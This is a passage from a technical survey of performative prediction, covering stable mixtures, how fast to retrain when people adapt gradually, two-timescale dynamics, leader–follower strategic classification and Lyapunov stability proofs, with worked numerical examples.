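An example from Farina and Perdomo shows why. It is the running example with a = 0, b = 2/3 and predictions between 0 and 1 minute. Suppose the platform predicts 0 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¾. Visitors watch for 0 minutes in the first case and 0.67 in the second, for a weighted average of 0.5. The best single prediction for the pooled data is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/24. The mixture has the same average loss, so it is exactly stable. But the mixture's average prediction is 0.75, and if the platform deployed that prediction, visitors would watch for 0.5 minutes. The only stable point is 0, and ordinary retraining would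 converge to it.

The stricter condition requires the average of S(θ)·(θ − θ′) over the mixture to be at most δ for every θ′, where S(θ) is the slope that the method with few deployments measures. The platform's mixture fails this condition. The slope is 0 when the platform predicts 0 and ⅓ when it predicts 1, so the average is 0.25 when θ′ is 0. The cutting method produces mixtures that satisfy the condition if it collects enough data from each deployment.

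For such a mixture, Farina and Perdomo proved that the average model has a stability gap of at most

δ + ½(εβ − γ)·V

where ε is the sensitivity and V is never negative. V adds up how far the drawn models lie, in average squared distance, from their own average and from the best fit to the data that the average induces. Moving from the data of each drawn model to the data of the average changes the slopes by at most εβ per unit of distance, while the curvature γ works in the opposite direction. When ρ is at most 1, εβ is no larger than γ, so the second term cannot be positive, and the average model is stable to accuracy δ.

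The number of deployments does not grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas repeated retraining can need hundreds of rounds at ρ = 0.99. But when ρ is near 1, a small gap is as weak a sign of convergence as a small change between consecutive models. In the running example with b = 0.9, a model 0.45 minutes from the stable point has a gap of only 0.001.

Averaging models can destroy stability when ρ is above 1 or the response jumps. In the threshold example, the average of 0.5 and 0.504 is 0.502. Deploying 0.502 alone makes every outcome 0, so the next refit returns 0.

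### What a mixture gives up

Farina and Perdomo argue that an organization with a stable mixture has no incentive to retrain, but this is true only if the organization pools the data from all its models. In the threshold example, everyone who received the forecast 0.5 has outcome 1, and everyone who received 0.504 has outcome 0. An analyst looking at either group alone would conclude that the forecast was badly wrong and refit the model, which would restart the cycle.

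When the organization refits to all past data, consecutive forecasts differ by less than 0.01 from round 52 onwards, but the outcome for the whole population still flips every round. Someone who watched only the parameters would mistakenly think the loop had converged.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the models, so a mixture can include bad ones if it draws them rarely. For example, the uniform mixture over 100 rounds gives one person in a hundred the first forecast, 0, which is off by 1. A safety limit can also hold on average over the mixture while some of the models violate it.

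Randomizing also means that chance affects how people fare. Farina and Perdomo use Wisconsin's graduation forecasts to motivate mixtures, since each student responds to the forecast they receive. But two students with the same record could then receive different forecasts, and only one of them might get extra help. The state could instead draw one model a year for everybody, but then a student's luck would depend on their graduation year. Drawing a model for each person also requires that people do not affect each other the way drivers on a shared road do, while drawing one each year requires that last year's model no longer influences anyone.

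Stability does not rule out a runaway loop either, although Farina and Perdomo present their result as an explanation of why common algorithms prevent one. In the running example with a = −0.4 and b = 1.2, the platform might choose to limit predictions to at most 10 minutes. Retraining from 3 then raises the prediction until the limit stops it at 10. Visitors watch for 11.6 minutes, and 10 is the closest permitted prediction, so the model is stable.

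Drawing a model at random for each person also serves as an experiment. In the threshold example, comparing the people who received 0.5 with those who received 0.504 would reveal the jump between the two values. If the jump comes from the organization's own cutoff, as when a school helps only students below a certain score, the organization could change its response gradually around the cutoff. This can make the distribution map continuous, in which case a stable point exists.

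## Choosing how fast to retrain when people adapt gradually

The distribution map assumes that people respond fully to each model before the next retraining and forget all earlier models. In practice, a loan applicant may need months to build a credit history, and drivers may take weeks to notice a new parking price. The data then depend on how far people have adapted as well as on the current model. The organization can therefore also choose how fast to retrain relative to how fast people adapt.

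### Short-run and long-run feedback

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, describe gradual adaptation with a transition map, Tr. If the data had the distribution dₜ₋₁ in the last round and the organization now deploys θₜ, the new distribution is

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

If the organization keeps the same model and the map brings distributions closer together, the population settles on one distribution for that model. This long-run distribution takes the place of D(θ). A model and its long-run distribution form a stable pair if the model is the best fit to that distribution.

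In the simplest case, known as geometric adaptation, a share κ of people adjust to the current model in each round and the rest carry on as before:

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − κ)d + κD(θ)

Feedback can be weak over one round but strong in the long run. Suppose average viewing in the new round is 1 + 0.6m + 0.6θ, where m is average viewing in the last round and θ is the platform's prediction. One more predicted minute adds 0.6 minutes in the first round, and part of that extra viewing carries over into later rounds. If the platform keeps the prediction in place, the total effect is 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 minutes. If it refits fully every round, the next prediction is 1 + 1.2θ, so predictions grow without limit. Brown and colleagues use this example, with a general coefficient in place of 0.6, to show that retraining can diverge even when the one-round response is well below 1. It diverges when the coefficient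 exceeds ½, which is also when the long-run feedback b exceeds 1.

A randomized comparison of two models also underestimates the effect if it ends too early. Under geometric adaptation, only a share 1 − (1 − κ)ⁿ of the full effect appears after n rounds. With κ = 0.1, a five-round experiment would measure b as 0.61 when its true value is 1.5.

### Two speeds in the running example

Let average watch time m adapt at speed κ, and let the platform make partial updates with step size η:

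m′ = m + κ(a + bθ − m)
θ′ = θ + η(m − θ)

Both stop changing only when m = θ = a/(1 − b), so the speeds do not affect the stable point. To see whether the loop reaches it, let u and v be the distances of m and θ from that point. Then

u′ = (1 − κ)u + κbv
v′ = ηu + (1 − η)v

The eigenvalues z of this system solve z² − Sz + P = 0, where S = 2 − κ − η and P = (1 − κ)(1 − η) − κηb. Both have an absolute value below 1 exactly when three conditions hold:

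- 1 − S + P > 0, which simplifies to κη(1 − b) > 0 and so to b < 1.
- 1 + S + P > 0, which simplifies to 4 − 2κ − 2η + κη(1 − b) > 0. This is always true when b < 1 and both speeds are between 0 and 1.
- P < 1, which simplifies to κη(1 − b) < κ + η. Dividing by κη gives 1/κ + 1/η > 1 − b.

For speeds between 0 and 1, the loop is therefore stable exactly when b is below 1 and 1/κ + 1/η exceeds 1 − b. If a share κ of people adjust each round, a person takes 1/κ rounds on average to adjust, so the second condition requires the adjustment times of people and the model to add up to more than 1 − b. The table gives the factor by which the error eventually grows or shrinks each round.

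| b | κ | η | Factor per round | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | growing oscillation |
| −4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.81 | shrinking oscillation |
| −4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.81 | shrinking oscillation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | steady approach |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | slower steady approach |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 | runs away |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.02 | runs away more slowly |

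Slowing either the retraining or people's adaptation stops the overreaction at b = −4. No choice of speeds helps at b = 1.2, because the first condition does not depend on either speed.

A platform can also move too slowly. With b = −4 and κ = 0.5, the best step size is about 0.03, which shrinks the error by 26% per round. At a step size of 0.01, the error shrinks by only about 5% per round.

### Moving less, waiting longer and using fresh data

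In these equations, the platform trains on data from before people reacted to the current model. This happens when collecting data and fitting a model take a whole round. If the platform can instead train on the new average m′, the loop is stable when b is below 1 and

−b < (2/κ − 1)(2/η − 1)

With both speeds at 0.5, retraining on the fresher data is stable for any b between −9 and 1, while retraining on the older data is stable only between −3 and 1. At b = −4, oscillations grow by 12% per round with the older data but halve every round with the fresher data. A platform with strongly self-defeating feedback may therefore gain more from a faster data pipeline than from smaller steps.

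Brown and colleagues also study delayed retraining, in which the organization keeps a model until the population has nearly settled and then refits fully. This is a different way of slowing down from taking small steps, and it can make matters worse. If the platform refits fully on fresh data every r rounds, each refit multiplies the error by

b + (1 − b)(1 − κ)ʳ

With b = −4 and κ = 0.2, retraining every round gives a factor of 0, so the first refit lands on the stable point. Waiting two rounds gives a factor of −0.8, so the loop oscillates around the stable point and slowly converges. Waiting three rounds gives −1.44, and the loop diverges. Slow adaptation damps the overreaction, but waiting lets it develop fully. A long wait would help only if the platform also took a small step at the end of it.

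When feedback is mild, waiting longer between retrainings means fewer retrainings but more rounds to reach the same accuracy. With b = κ = 0.5, retraining every round shrinks the error by 25% per round. Retraining every third round shrinks it by 44% per retraining, but only 17% per round. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining every round gets within δ of the stable pair in a number of rounds proportional to log(1/δ), while their bound for delayed retraining is proportional to the square of log(1/δ).

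They also extended the 2020 credit-scoring simulation to a population in which information spreads unevenly, with three equal groups reacting to the current model, the previous model and the model before that. At the two lower sensitivities they tried, 1 and 25, waiting until all three groups had caught up needed fewer retrainings than retraining every round. Retraining every round took less time than waiting in all their settings.

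The delay between groups also affected who benefited. At a sensitivity of 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more favorable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds under ordinary retraining, and 2.09% more when the lender waited. The difference disappeared as the model stabilized. Brown and colleagues had conjectured that waiting would be fairer, but they found no clear advantage for either method.

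With three such groups in the running example, retraining every round converges for any b between −3 and 1, because the slower groups are still reacting to older models, which dampens the swings. If each retraining waits for every group to catch up, convergence again requires b to be between −1 and 1.

### When one side must be much faster than the other

With a single prediction, small steps on both sides are enough whenever b is below 1, even if the two speeds are equal. With several predictions, the two speeds may need to differ substantially. In the example of the video and its sequel, suppose that each predicted minute for the video adds 3 minutes to the sequel's viewing, while each predicted minute for the sequel takes 3 minutes away from the video's. The eigenvalues of the response are then 3i and −3i. If κ and η are both 0.02, the error grows by about 0.5% per round, and changing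 both to another shared value doesn't make it shrink. If people adapt at speed 0.5 and the platform keeps its step size at 0.02, the error shrinks by about 1% per round.

For very small steps, an eigenvalue x + iy with x below 1 leads to a shrinking error exactly when

(κ/η + 2 + η/κ)(1 − x) > y²

The first bracket has its lowest value, 4, when the two speeds are equal. For the video and its sequel it has to exceed 9, so one side must be at least about seven times as fast as the other. If their speeds are closer than that, the delays on the two sides add up, and corrections arrive after the error has changed direction.

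Two-timescale stochastic approximation is the general theory of such systems when the observations are noisy. Each variable has its own step size, κₜ or ηₜ, and the ratio ηₜ/κₜ tends to zero, as it does when κₜ = t^(−0.6) and ηₜ = 1/t. Each sequence of step sizes has an infinite sum, so the variables can move any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so the noise averages out.

The analysis has two steps. To the fast variable, the slow one seems to stand still. In the running example, m therefore approaches its equilibrium for the current model, a + bθ. The slow variable then behaves as if the fast one were always at that equilibrium. Replacing m with a + bθ gives the reduced equation

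dθ/ds = a + bθ − θ

where s is time on the slow scale. Its solution converges when b is below 1. In general, the fast variable needs a single attracting equilibrium for every θ, the reduced equation needs an attracting point, and both variables must stay bounded.

A platform cannot make people adapt in ever smaller steps, but it can shrink its own steps, which also sends the ratio to zero. Refitting to all past data shrinks them automatically, because round t gets a weight of 1/t. With b = −4, this refitting eventually settles the loop. With b = 1.2, the error grows roughly like t^0.2, so it doubles each time the number of rounds increases 32-fold.

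### What theory guarantees for slow populations

Brown and colleagues state their main theorem in terms of joint sensitivity, ε, which bounds how far the new distribution moves per unit of change in either the old distribution or the model. If ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, full retraining converges at a linear rate to a single stable pair of distribution and model. Because the smoothness β is never smaller than the convexity γ, this condition requires ε to be below ½. Under geometric adaptation, ε is at least 1 − κ, so the theorem covers only populations in which more than half the people adjust every round.

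Slow populations are not actually an obstacle. Let ε now be the ordinary sensitivity of D, and let W be the Wasserstein distance from the current distribution to the stable one. A full refit gives a model at most (β/γ)W from the stable model, so under geometric adaptation the next distance is at most

(1 − κ)W + κε(β/γ)W = (1 − κ(1 − ρ))W

where ρ is the usual contraction ratio. If ρ is below 1, this distance shrinks for every positive κ, however small. Slow adaptation only delays convergence. With ρ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the bound on the error shrinks by 5% per round instead of 50%.

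*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) covers platforms that update and deploy their model after every observation. Li and Wai describe the population as a Markov chain, whose next state depends only on its current state, the deployed model and chance. Each observation is biased because people have not finished adapting. Smaller update steps reduce the harm from this bias, because the model changes less while the effect of earlier models fades. Li and Wai proved that, for ρ below 1 and suitable step sizes, the average squared distance to the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k observations, the same rate as when people respond immediately. The constant factor is larger when the population takes longer to settle. In their credit-scoring simulation, slower adaptation delayed convergence slightly.

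In November 2026, Farina and Perdomo published a version of their paper on no-regret algorithms that extends the Regret/T bound to data that depend in any way on the whole history of models. They call the resulting sequence of models stable.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Like other forms of stability, it compares the models with a fixed alternative on the same data, although that alternative would have produced different data. The models also may never settle. For example, when the platform refits to all past data with b = 1.2 and no limit on viewing, its predictions rise forever, even though the average gap to the best fixed prediction tends to zero. Because the data depend on the order of the models, the organization cannot stop learning and draw from its old models at random, as it could with a stable mixture.

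### Parking prices in San Francisco

Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, estimated the speed of adaptation from SFpark, a San Francisco pilot that adjusted street parking prices about every eight weeks, aiming to keep 60% to 80% of spaces occupied. They estimated that on one block of Beach Street, raising the price by one dollar per hour eventually lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points. They also estimated that 95.9% of the outstanding adjustment remains after each week, so κ is about 0.04.

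At that speed, only 28% of a price change's effect is visible after eight weeks, and it takes 55 weeks to reach 90%. Suppose the city wants to lower occupancy from 90% to 70%. The estimates imply a price increase of about $1.27, but after eight weeks occupancy would have fallen only to 84%. If the city mistook this drop for the full effect, it would conclude that it needed an increase of about $4.50.

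Ray and colleagues look for the optimal point, here the price with the lowest loss once drivers have adapted. Their algorithm keeps each price fixed for a period before adjusting it. If the organization can compute the slope of the loss, including the effect of its decision on the data, the squared error falls below δ after roughly 1/δ rounds. If it only observes losses, it needs roughly d²/δ² rounds to reach the same error with d prices.

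In the simulation, the method changed prices every eight weeks and came close to the optimal price on Beach Street, while the city's actual prices stayed far from it. The version that used only observed losses did better with more frequent changes, because it learns from trying different prices. But the simulated drivers follow the fitted model exactly, so it is unclear whether the method would have beaten SFpark on real streets. On one block, the fit implied that higher prices attract drivers, which suggests that other changes in demand affected the estimates.

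### Searching for the optimal point when the response is unknown

When people adapt gradually, the usual goal is to minimize the long-term performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that would arise if the organization kept it forever. This excludes losses while people are still adapting. Finding the best single model is easier than the general reinforcement learning problem of choosing a different model for each state of the population. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that every round provides samples from the current distribution, which give more information about good models than a single reward would.

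*Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (Liu, Li and Wai, 2024) gives an algorithm that searches for this target without a model of how people respond. In each period, the algorithm deploys a slightly altered model, θ + δu, where u is a random direction and δ is the size of the change. It then multiplies the observed loss by (d/δ)u, where d is the number of parameters. Once people have adapted, the average of this product approximates the slope of the long-term risk. A smaller δ makes the approximation more accurate, but the variance of the estimate grows like 1/δ².

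The "two timescales" in the title are the rates at which the algorithm shrinks δ and the model's step size, not the timescales of the population and the model. δ shrinks like k^(−1/6) and the step size shrinks faster, like k^(−2/3), so that the growing noise does not overwhelm the updates. The periods also lengthen slowly to give people time to adapt.

Evaluating two models on the same data and subtracting the results reduces noise in ordinary optimization, but it does not work here because the comparison leaves out the model's effect on the data. Liu and colleagues show in a simulation that this method converges to the wrong point.

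Their theorem allows non-convex losses, but it only guarantees a point where the slope is close to zero. In their one-parameter test problem, the slope is zero at −2, 0 and 4, and only 4 is optimal. The average squared slope falls in proportion to T^(−1/3) after T periods, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many periods.

Knowing more about the response makes the search faster. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) allows each person's state to follow nonlinear dynamics. Its algorithm uses current data and an estimate of how the long-run distribution would change with the decision. The average squared slope over T rounds then falls in proportion to 1/√T, the same rate as for nonconvex problems with fixed data, so a tenfold reduction takes only 100 times as many rounds.

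The main example is a political party that picks the positions most popular with voters, whose opinions shift in response. If the party anticipates this shift, it can raise its support partly by changing what voters believe. This is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, and a faster algorithm makes it more effective.

### Why outside drift limits how slowly a platform can retrain

The stable point itself may move for reasons unrelated to the model. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the average squared distance to a moving stable point when people respond immediately. Apart from constants and a term that fades with time, the bound for a fixed step size η is

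ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

where σ is the size of the noise, Δ is how far the stable point moves per round, and μ measures how strongly the updates pull the model towards it. The first term falls as η shrinks, because small steps average out the noise. The second rises, because small steps leave the model further behind. The sum is smallest at η = (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3), unless that exceeds the largest step the theorem allows.

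In the running example with b = 0.5, μ is 1 − b = 0.5. Suppose the platform updates after each visitor, individual watch times have a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the stable point rises by 0.01 minutes per visitor. The formula gives a step size of about 0.07, with a typical error of about 0.39 minutes. With a step size of 0.01, the model lags the stable point by about 2 minutes. A platform that slows down to prevent oscillation may therefore keep the loop stable but have a model that is always out of date.

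### How relative speed can decide where the loop settles

When a loop has several stable points, the speeds can determine which one it reaches. The earlier example with b = 1.2 and limited viewing time has stable points at 0.8, 2 and 3.2 minutes. Suppose people currently watch a video for 2.5 minutes on average, but the platform's newly deployed model predicts 1.6. If people adapt quickly (κ = 0.5) and the platform updates slowly (η = 0.1), viewing time drops in response to the low prediction before the platform corrects it, and the loop settles at 0.8. If the speeds are swapped, the platform raises its prediction before viewing time falls far, and the loop settles at 3.2.

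Speed can also change what each side aims for. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) treats the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, and shows that the side that updates more slowly becomes the leader. Suppose spammers change their emails once a week. If the email provider updates its filter every few months, the spammers have time to find the best way around each version, so the provider should choose a filter that works well after they have adapted. If the provider instead retrains every few hours, the spammers face a new filter almost immediately, so they do best to choose emails that lead to a favorable filter rather than emails that beat the current one.

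Zrnic and colleagues proved that when the provider updates much more slowly than the spammers, simple learning rules lead to average losses close to those at the provider's best outcome as leader. When the provider updates much faster, the losses approach those at the spammers' best outcome as leader. Both results assume that both sides learn well in the long run, and the first also requires the provider's loss after adaptation to be convex. If people adapt by gradient steps on a suitably curved loss, the first result needs only a moderate difference in speed.

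Both sides can do better when the organization follows. In one of their examples, an organization fits a linear regression, and everyone can shift their features by up to B to raise their predicted outcome. Suppose B = 2 and the true weights have length 1. If people shift by a distance s in the direction of the true weights, the best model's weights are the true weights divided by 1 + s², so the shift raises their predictions by s/(1 + s²).

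When the organization leads, people face a fixed model and shift as far as they can, to s = 2. The organization anticipates this, and people gain 0.4. When people lead, they stop at s = 1, because going further would make the organization reduce the weights too much. They gain 0.5, and the organization's loss from the shifting falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

The gain depends on this regression having no intercept. Everyone moves by the same amount, so an intercept could cancel the shift completely, and the organization would do equally well in either order. The logistic regression example is stronger evidence, because only people with the unfavorable label shift their features. In that example, neither side ever does worse when people lead. In simulations, both sides did better with people leading when people had a large budget for shifting, and the order made no difference in the long run when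 the budget was small.

People also have to act as a group to lead. One spammer among thousands barely affects the filter and has little reason to hold back for the group's benefit. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who log off together until the drop in supply raises fares, then log back on. Without such coordination, faster retraining leaves people reacting to whichever model they currently face, as in the two-variable system.

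## Proving stability with a Lyapunov function

The exact test for two speeds works because that loop is linear and has a single prediction. When the response is nonlinear or noisy, researchers usually look instead for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every round.

Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, show why such a function proves convergence. Suppose V is 1 at the start. V never rises, so the loop stays in the region where V is at most 1. V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. If that limit were positive, the loop would always stay at least some fixed distance from the fixed point. When V and the update are continuous and the region is closed and bounded, V would then drop by at least some fixed positive amount each round. Enough of these drops would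 push V below its limit, so the limit must be zero.

If each round also reduces V to at most r times its previous value, where r < 1, then V is at most rᵗ times its starting value after t rounds. When people respond immediately and the contraction ratio ρ is below 1, the squared distance to the stable point is a Lyapunov function for full retraining, with r = ρ².

### Why the distance to the fixed point can rise

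When people adapt gradually, the distance from the stable point can rise even though the loop is stable. In the running example with a = 10 and b = −4, the stable point is 2 minutes. People adapt at speed κ = 0.5, and the platform's step size is η = 0.02. Suppose the platform predicts 2.1 minutes while people still watch for 2. One round later, the prediction is 2.098 and viewing time has dropped to 1.8. The combined distance of the prediction and viewing time from 2 has grown from 0.1 to 0.22, although the errors eventually shrink by about 13% per round.

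The distance is misleading because it treats viewing of 2 minutes as correct. Under a prediction of 2.1, people would eventually watch for only 1.6 minutes, so they still have 0.4 minutes of adjustment to make. Let y be this lag, meaning current average viewing minus the level at which it would settle under the current model. From here on, let θ be the model's distance from the stable point. The loop from the previous section then becomes

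θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.02y
y′ = 0.58y − 0.4θ

An update would remove 10% of the model's error if there were no lag, and half of the lag would disappear if the model didn't change. But when the model changes, the level at which viewing would settle moves four times as far in the opposite direction, which creates new lag.

Neither θ² nor y² is a Lyapunov function, because either can increase from zero. The next update makes an exactly right model wrong if people lag behind, and it creates a lag if people have fully adapted to a wrong model.

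### Weighting the model's error against the lag

A weighted sum of the two can work. With V = θ² + 0.05y², substituting the equations gives

V′ = 0.818θ² + 0.0128θy + 0.0172y²

This is at most 0.82V if the difference, 0.002θ² − 0.0128θy + 0.0238y², is never negative. Only the cross term θy can make it negative, since the squared terms have positive coefficients. It never does, because the square of its coefficient (0.00016) is less than four times the product of the other two (0.00019). V therefore falls to at most 82% of its value every round. In the example above, it falls from 0.018 to 0.0114 while the distance more than doubles.

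The weight is 0.05 because this makes the effects of the lag and the model on each other largely cancel in the cross term. The lag moves the model by 0.02y, and the model's error moves the lag by −0.4θ. These effects have opposite signs, and the weight matches their coefficients, since 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

Faster updates strengthen the coupling. For a general step size η, the coefficient −0.4 becomes −20η, and the share of the lag that remains, 0.58, becomes 0.5 + 4η. The weight of 0.05 works for any η below about 0.095, and no weight works above that.

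*On Fixed-Time Stability for a Class of Singularly Perturbed Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2024) describes the general method, which Saberi and Khalil introduced for continuous-time systems. The method uses two Lyapunov functions, one for the slow variable, assuming the fast one has already settled, and one for the fast variable, with the slow one held fixed. Their weighted sum decreases if a two-by-two matrix passes the same kind of test as above. The diagonal entries measure how quickly each variable settles, and the off-diagonal entries measure the coupling between them. As the gap between the speeds widens, the fast variable's entry grows without limit while the coupling stays the same, so the test succeeds once the gap is wide enough, provided the coupling terms satisfy certain bounds. Tang and colleagues extend the method to systems that reach their fixed point exactly, within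 a time limit that does not depend on where they start.

### A failed certificate does not prove instability

At η = 0.1 the loop is still stable, and the equations are θ′ = 0.5θ + 0.1y and y′ = 0.9y − 2θ. But V = θ² + 0.1y² does not prove stability, because it can increase. From θ = 0.1 and y = −0.5, the next model is exactly right (θ′ = 0), but the lag y moves to −0.65, and V rises from 0.035 to 0.042. Every other weight on y² also fails for some starting point.

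Adding a cross term solves the problem. The function

V = θ² − 0.2θy + 0.05y²

is positive everywhere except at the fixed point, and it falls to exactly 65% of its value in every round. From the same start, it drops from 0.0325 to 0.0211. The cross term takes account of whether the lag is currently pulling the model towards the stable point or away from it.

For a linear loop, we can find such a function systematically. We write the two equations as a matrix A, choose any positive definite matrix Q, such as the identity, and solve AᵀPA − P = −Q for P. Bof and colleagues prove that the loop converges from every start exactly when the solution P is positive definite, in which case xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function, where x lists the model's error and the lag. If this test fails, there is therefore some start from which the loop does not converge, whereas the loop may still converge from every start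 when the simple weighted sum fails.

*Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit limit on the slow step for loops that may be nonlinear. The paper notes that earlier results of this kind often prove only that a small enough step exists, or give very cautious bounds. Its formula requires the rate at which the fast part settles, the rate at which the slow part would settle if the fast part adapted instantly, and three constants for how strongly the parts react. For the loop with b = −4, the formula reduces to η < κ/(2|b|).

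| Method | Certifies step sizes below |
|---|---|
| Formula of Carnevale and colleagues | 0.0625 |
| Weighted sum θ² + cy² | 0.095 |
| Function with a cross term | 0.333 |

The last value is the true limit. The formula gives a stricter one because it depends only on the size of each effect, so it leaves out the cancellation between effects of opposite sign. But an organization can use the formula without knowing the exact equations.

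### What noise adds

Now suppose the platform updates its model on a single random visitor per round, whose watch time differs from the average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 minute. With η = 0.02, this error moves the model by 0.02 minutes in a typical round and the lag by four times as much. The products of the new error with θ and y are zero on average, so only its square adds to the expected value of V:

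E[V′] ≤ 0.82V + 0.0004 × (1 + 0.05 × 16) = 0.82V + 0.00072

This is a drift inequality. Applying it repeatedly shows that after t rounds the average of V is at most 0.82ᵗ times its starting value, plus 0.00072/0.18 = 0.004. As t grows, the first term shrinks to zero and only the 0.004 remains, so the model's typical long-run error is at most about 0.063 minutes. An exact calculation gives 0.05 minutes.

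For any step size up to 0.02, the same argument gives

E[V′] ≤ (1 − 9η)V + 1.8η²

with a floor of 0.2η. Halving the step halves the floor but roughly doubles the time needed to get there. Cutler and colleagues, in their work on moving stable points, recommend starting with a large step and repeatedly moving it halfway towards the final one. When noise is large compared with outside drift, this reaches the same accuracy much sooner than using the small step throughout.

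Steps that keep shrinking remove the floor. Let η = 2/(9n), where n = t + 12, and let K be the larger of 0.089 and 12 times the starting value of V. If the average of V is at most K/n in one round, the drift inequality limits it in the next to

(1 − 2/n)K/n + 0.089/n²

which is at most K/(n + 1). The average of V therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

This result concerns the average over many possible histories. Cutler and colleagues also proved that, when people respond immediately and ρ is below 1, the models in a single history converge to the stable point with probability 1. This requires the stable point to lie inside the permitted range and the steps to shrink like t^(−ν), with ν between ½ and 1.

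With constant steps, V can be expected to fall only while it is above the floor. A Foster function is a quantity that falls on average outside a bounded region. Finding one proves recurrence, meaning that the loop keeps returning to the region, though random errors may carry it out again. *On Composite Foster Functions* (Poveda and Abdelgalil, 2025) constructs such functions from separate ones for the slow and fast parts of a system. The systems it covers move continuously between random jumps. This might suit a setting where people adapt all the time and a platform deploys models at intervals, but the paper's applications are in control engineering.

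### Losses that are not convex

The functions so far measure the distance to a stable point. If the loss is not convex, as with most neural networks, retraining may have no unique best fit, and gradient steps may stop at a model that is not the best fit to its own data. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, therefore aim for a model where S(θ), the average slope of the loss on the data the model induces, is close to zero.

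Gradient steps do not necessarily lower the loss after deployment, because they leave out the model's effect on the data. This loss may therefore fail as a Lyapunov function, even though it seems a natural choice. S(θ) may not even be the gradient of any function. This happens when parameters affect each other's data unequally, as when a video helps its sequel but the sequel hurts the video.

Li and Wai use a function that changes every round. Let J(θ; φ) be the average loss of model θ on the data induced by φ. During round t, the data come from D(θₜ), and on those data a small enough gradient step makes progress on average:

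(η/2)‖S(θₜ)‖² ≤ J(θₜ; θₜ) − E[J(θₜ₊₁; θₜ)] + ½βσ²η²

where σ² limits the variance of the observed slopes. Deploying the new model then changes the data, and the loss may rise again. Sensitivity limits this rise to L_z·ε‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖, where L_z is the earlier bound on how fast the loss changes with the data.

Smaller steps do not remove this second effect, because the progress and the possible rise both shrink in proportion to η. Part of the error bound therefore remains. When σ limits the noise for all models, the average of ‖S(θₜ)‖² over T rounds is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus

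4L_z·ε(σ + L_z·ε)

If L_z·ε is 0.1, the remainder is 0.44 for σ = 1 and 0.04 without noise. As the number of updates per deployment and the number of deployments both grow, the bound approaches 16(L_z·ε)², or 0.16 for the same L_z·ε, regardless of the noise.

The theorem allows ρ to be 1 or more, which is consistent with the examples of divergence because it also assumes that the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the data, for every possible model. A second version uses total variation and assumes a bounded loss instead. The squared error in the running example meets neither condition unless predictions and watch times have limits. If sensitivity is high, the remainder may also be too large for the bound to be useful.

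In a simulation with a simple classifier, the squared slope dropped quickly and then leveled off, at a higher value when people responded more strongly. Li and Wai also trained a neural network with 3,421 parameters on a dataset of 4,601 emails, with simulated spammers who adapted to the spam filter. In that experiment, the final level hardly depended on how strongly the spammers responded, which Li and Wai suspect is due to how they simulated the response.

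If people also adapt gradually, the proof must account for their lag too. He and colleagues measure this lag as the Wasserstein distance between the current distribution and the one that would arise if the organization kept its current decision. Like y, this distance shrinks as people adapt and grows when the decision changes. He and colleagues combine a bound on this distance with a bound on the slope of the long-run loss. Their method leaves no permanent remainder because its updates include the decision's estimated effect on the data.

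### One energy for the model and the population

Sometimes the platform and its users are both, in effect, lowering the same quantity. In the running example with b = 0.5, let m be average viewing, measured like θ from the stable point, and consider the energy

E = ½(θ − m)² + ½m²

For small steps, the platform's update to θ and people's adaptation of m each lower the energy E, so E falls at any ratio of their speeds. A similar function exists for every b between 0 and 1. If b is negative, the two updates oppose each other, and no such shared energy function exists.

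*Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to whole populations. A partial differential equation describes how the distribution of people's features changes as they respond to the model, influence each other and drift at random. The energy is the sum of the loss, a penalty on people for moving away from a reference distribution, a term for their influence on each other, and a penalty for changing the model.

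When the platform and its users share an aim, such as good recommendations, both move down the gradient of this energy. Conger and colleagues proved that the gap between the energy and its minimum then shrinks exponentially. The proof requires a loss that is jointly convex in people's features and the model's parameters, a reference distribution at least as concentrated as some bell curve, and convex interactions between people.

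When people want to be misclassified, they push the energy up while the platform pushes it down. For this case, Conger and colleagues proved convergence only at the two extremes, where one side responds instantly to the other. Both proofs require the penalty for moving away from the reference distribution to outweigh what people gain from gaming the model. They left intermediate speeds open, though a simulation with similar speeds on both sides reached the same final state as the extremes. In these simulations, a population with a single peak split into two groups, which a model that tracks only the average would miss. The population also swung more widely when the classifier was slow.

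*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) uses total loss as a Lyapunov function when people choose among several services. Groups move towards services that predict them well, and each service retrains on its current users. Neither kind of update raises the total loss, even in rounds when one service's own loss rises. If the groups and services keep improving until they can do no better, any isolated local minimum of the total loss is stable. The proof assumes that losses are convex and that people change services but not their behavior.

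### Estimating the constants

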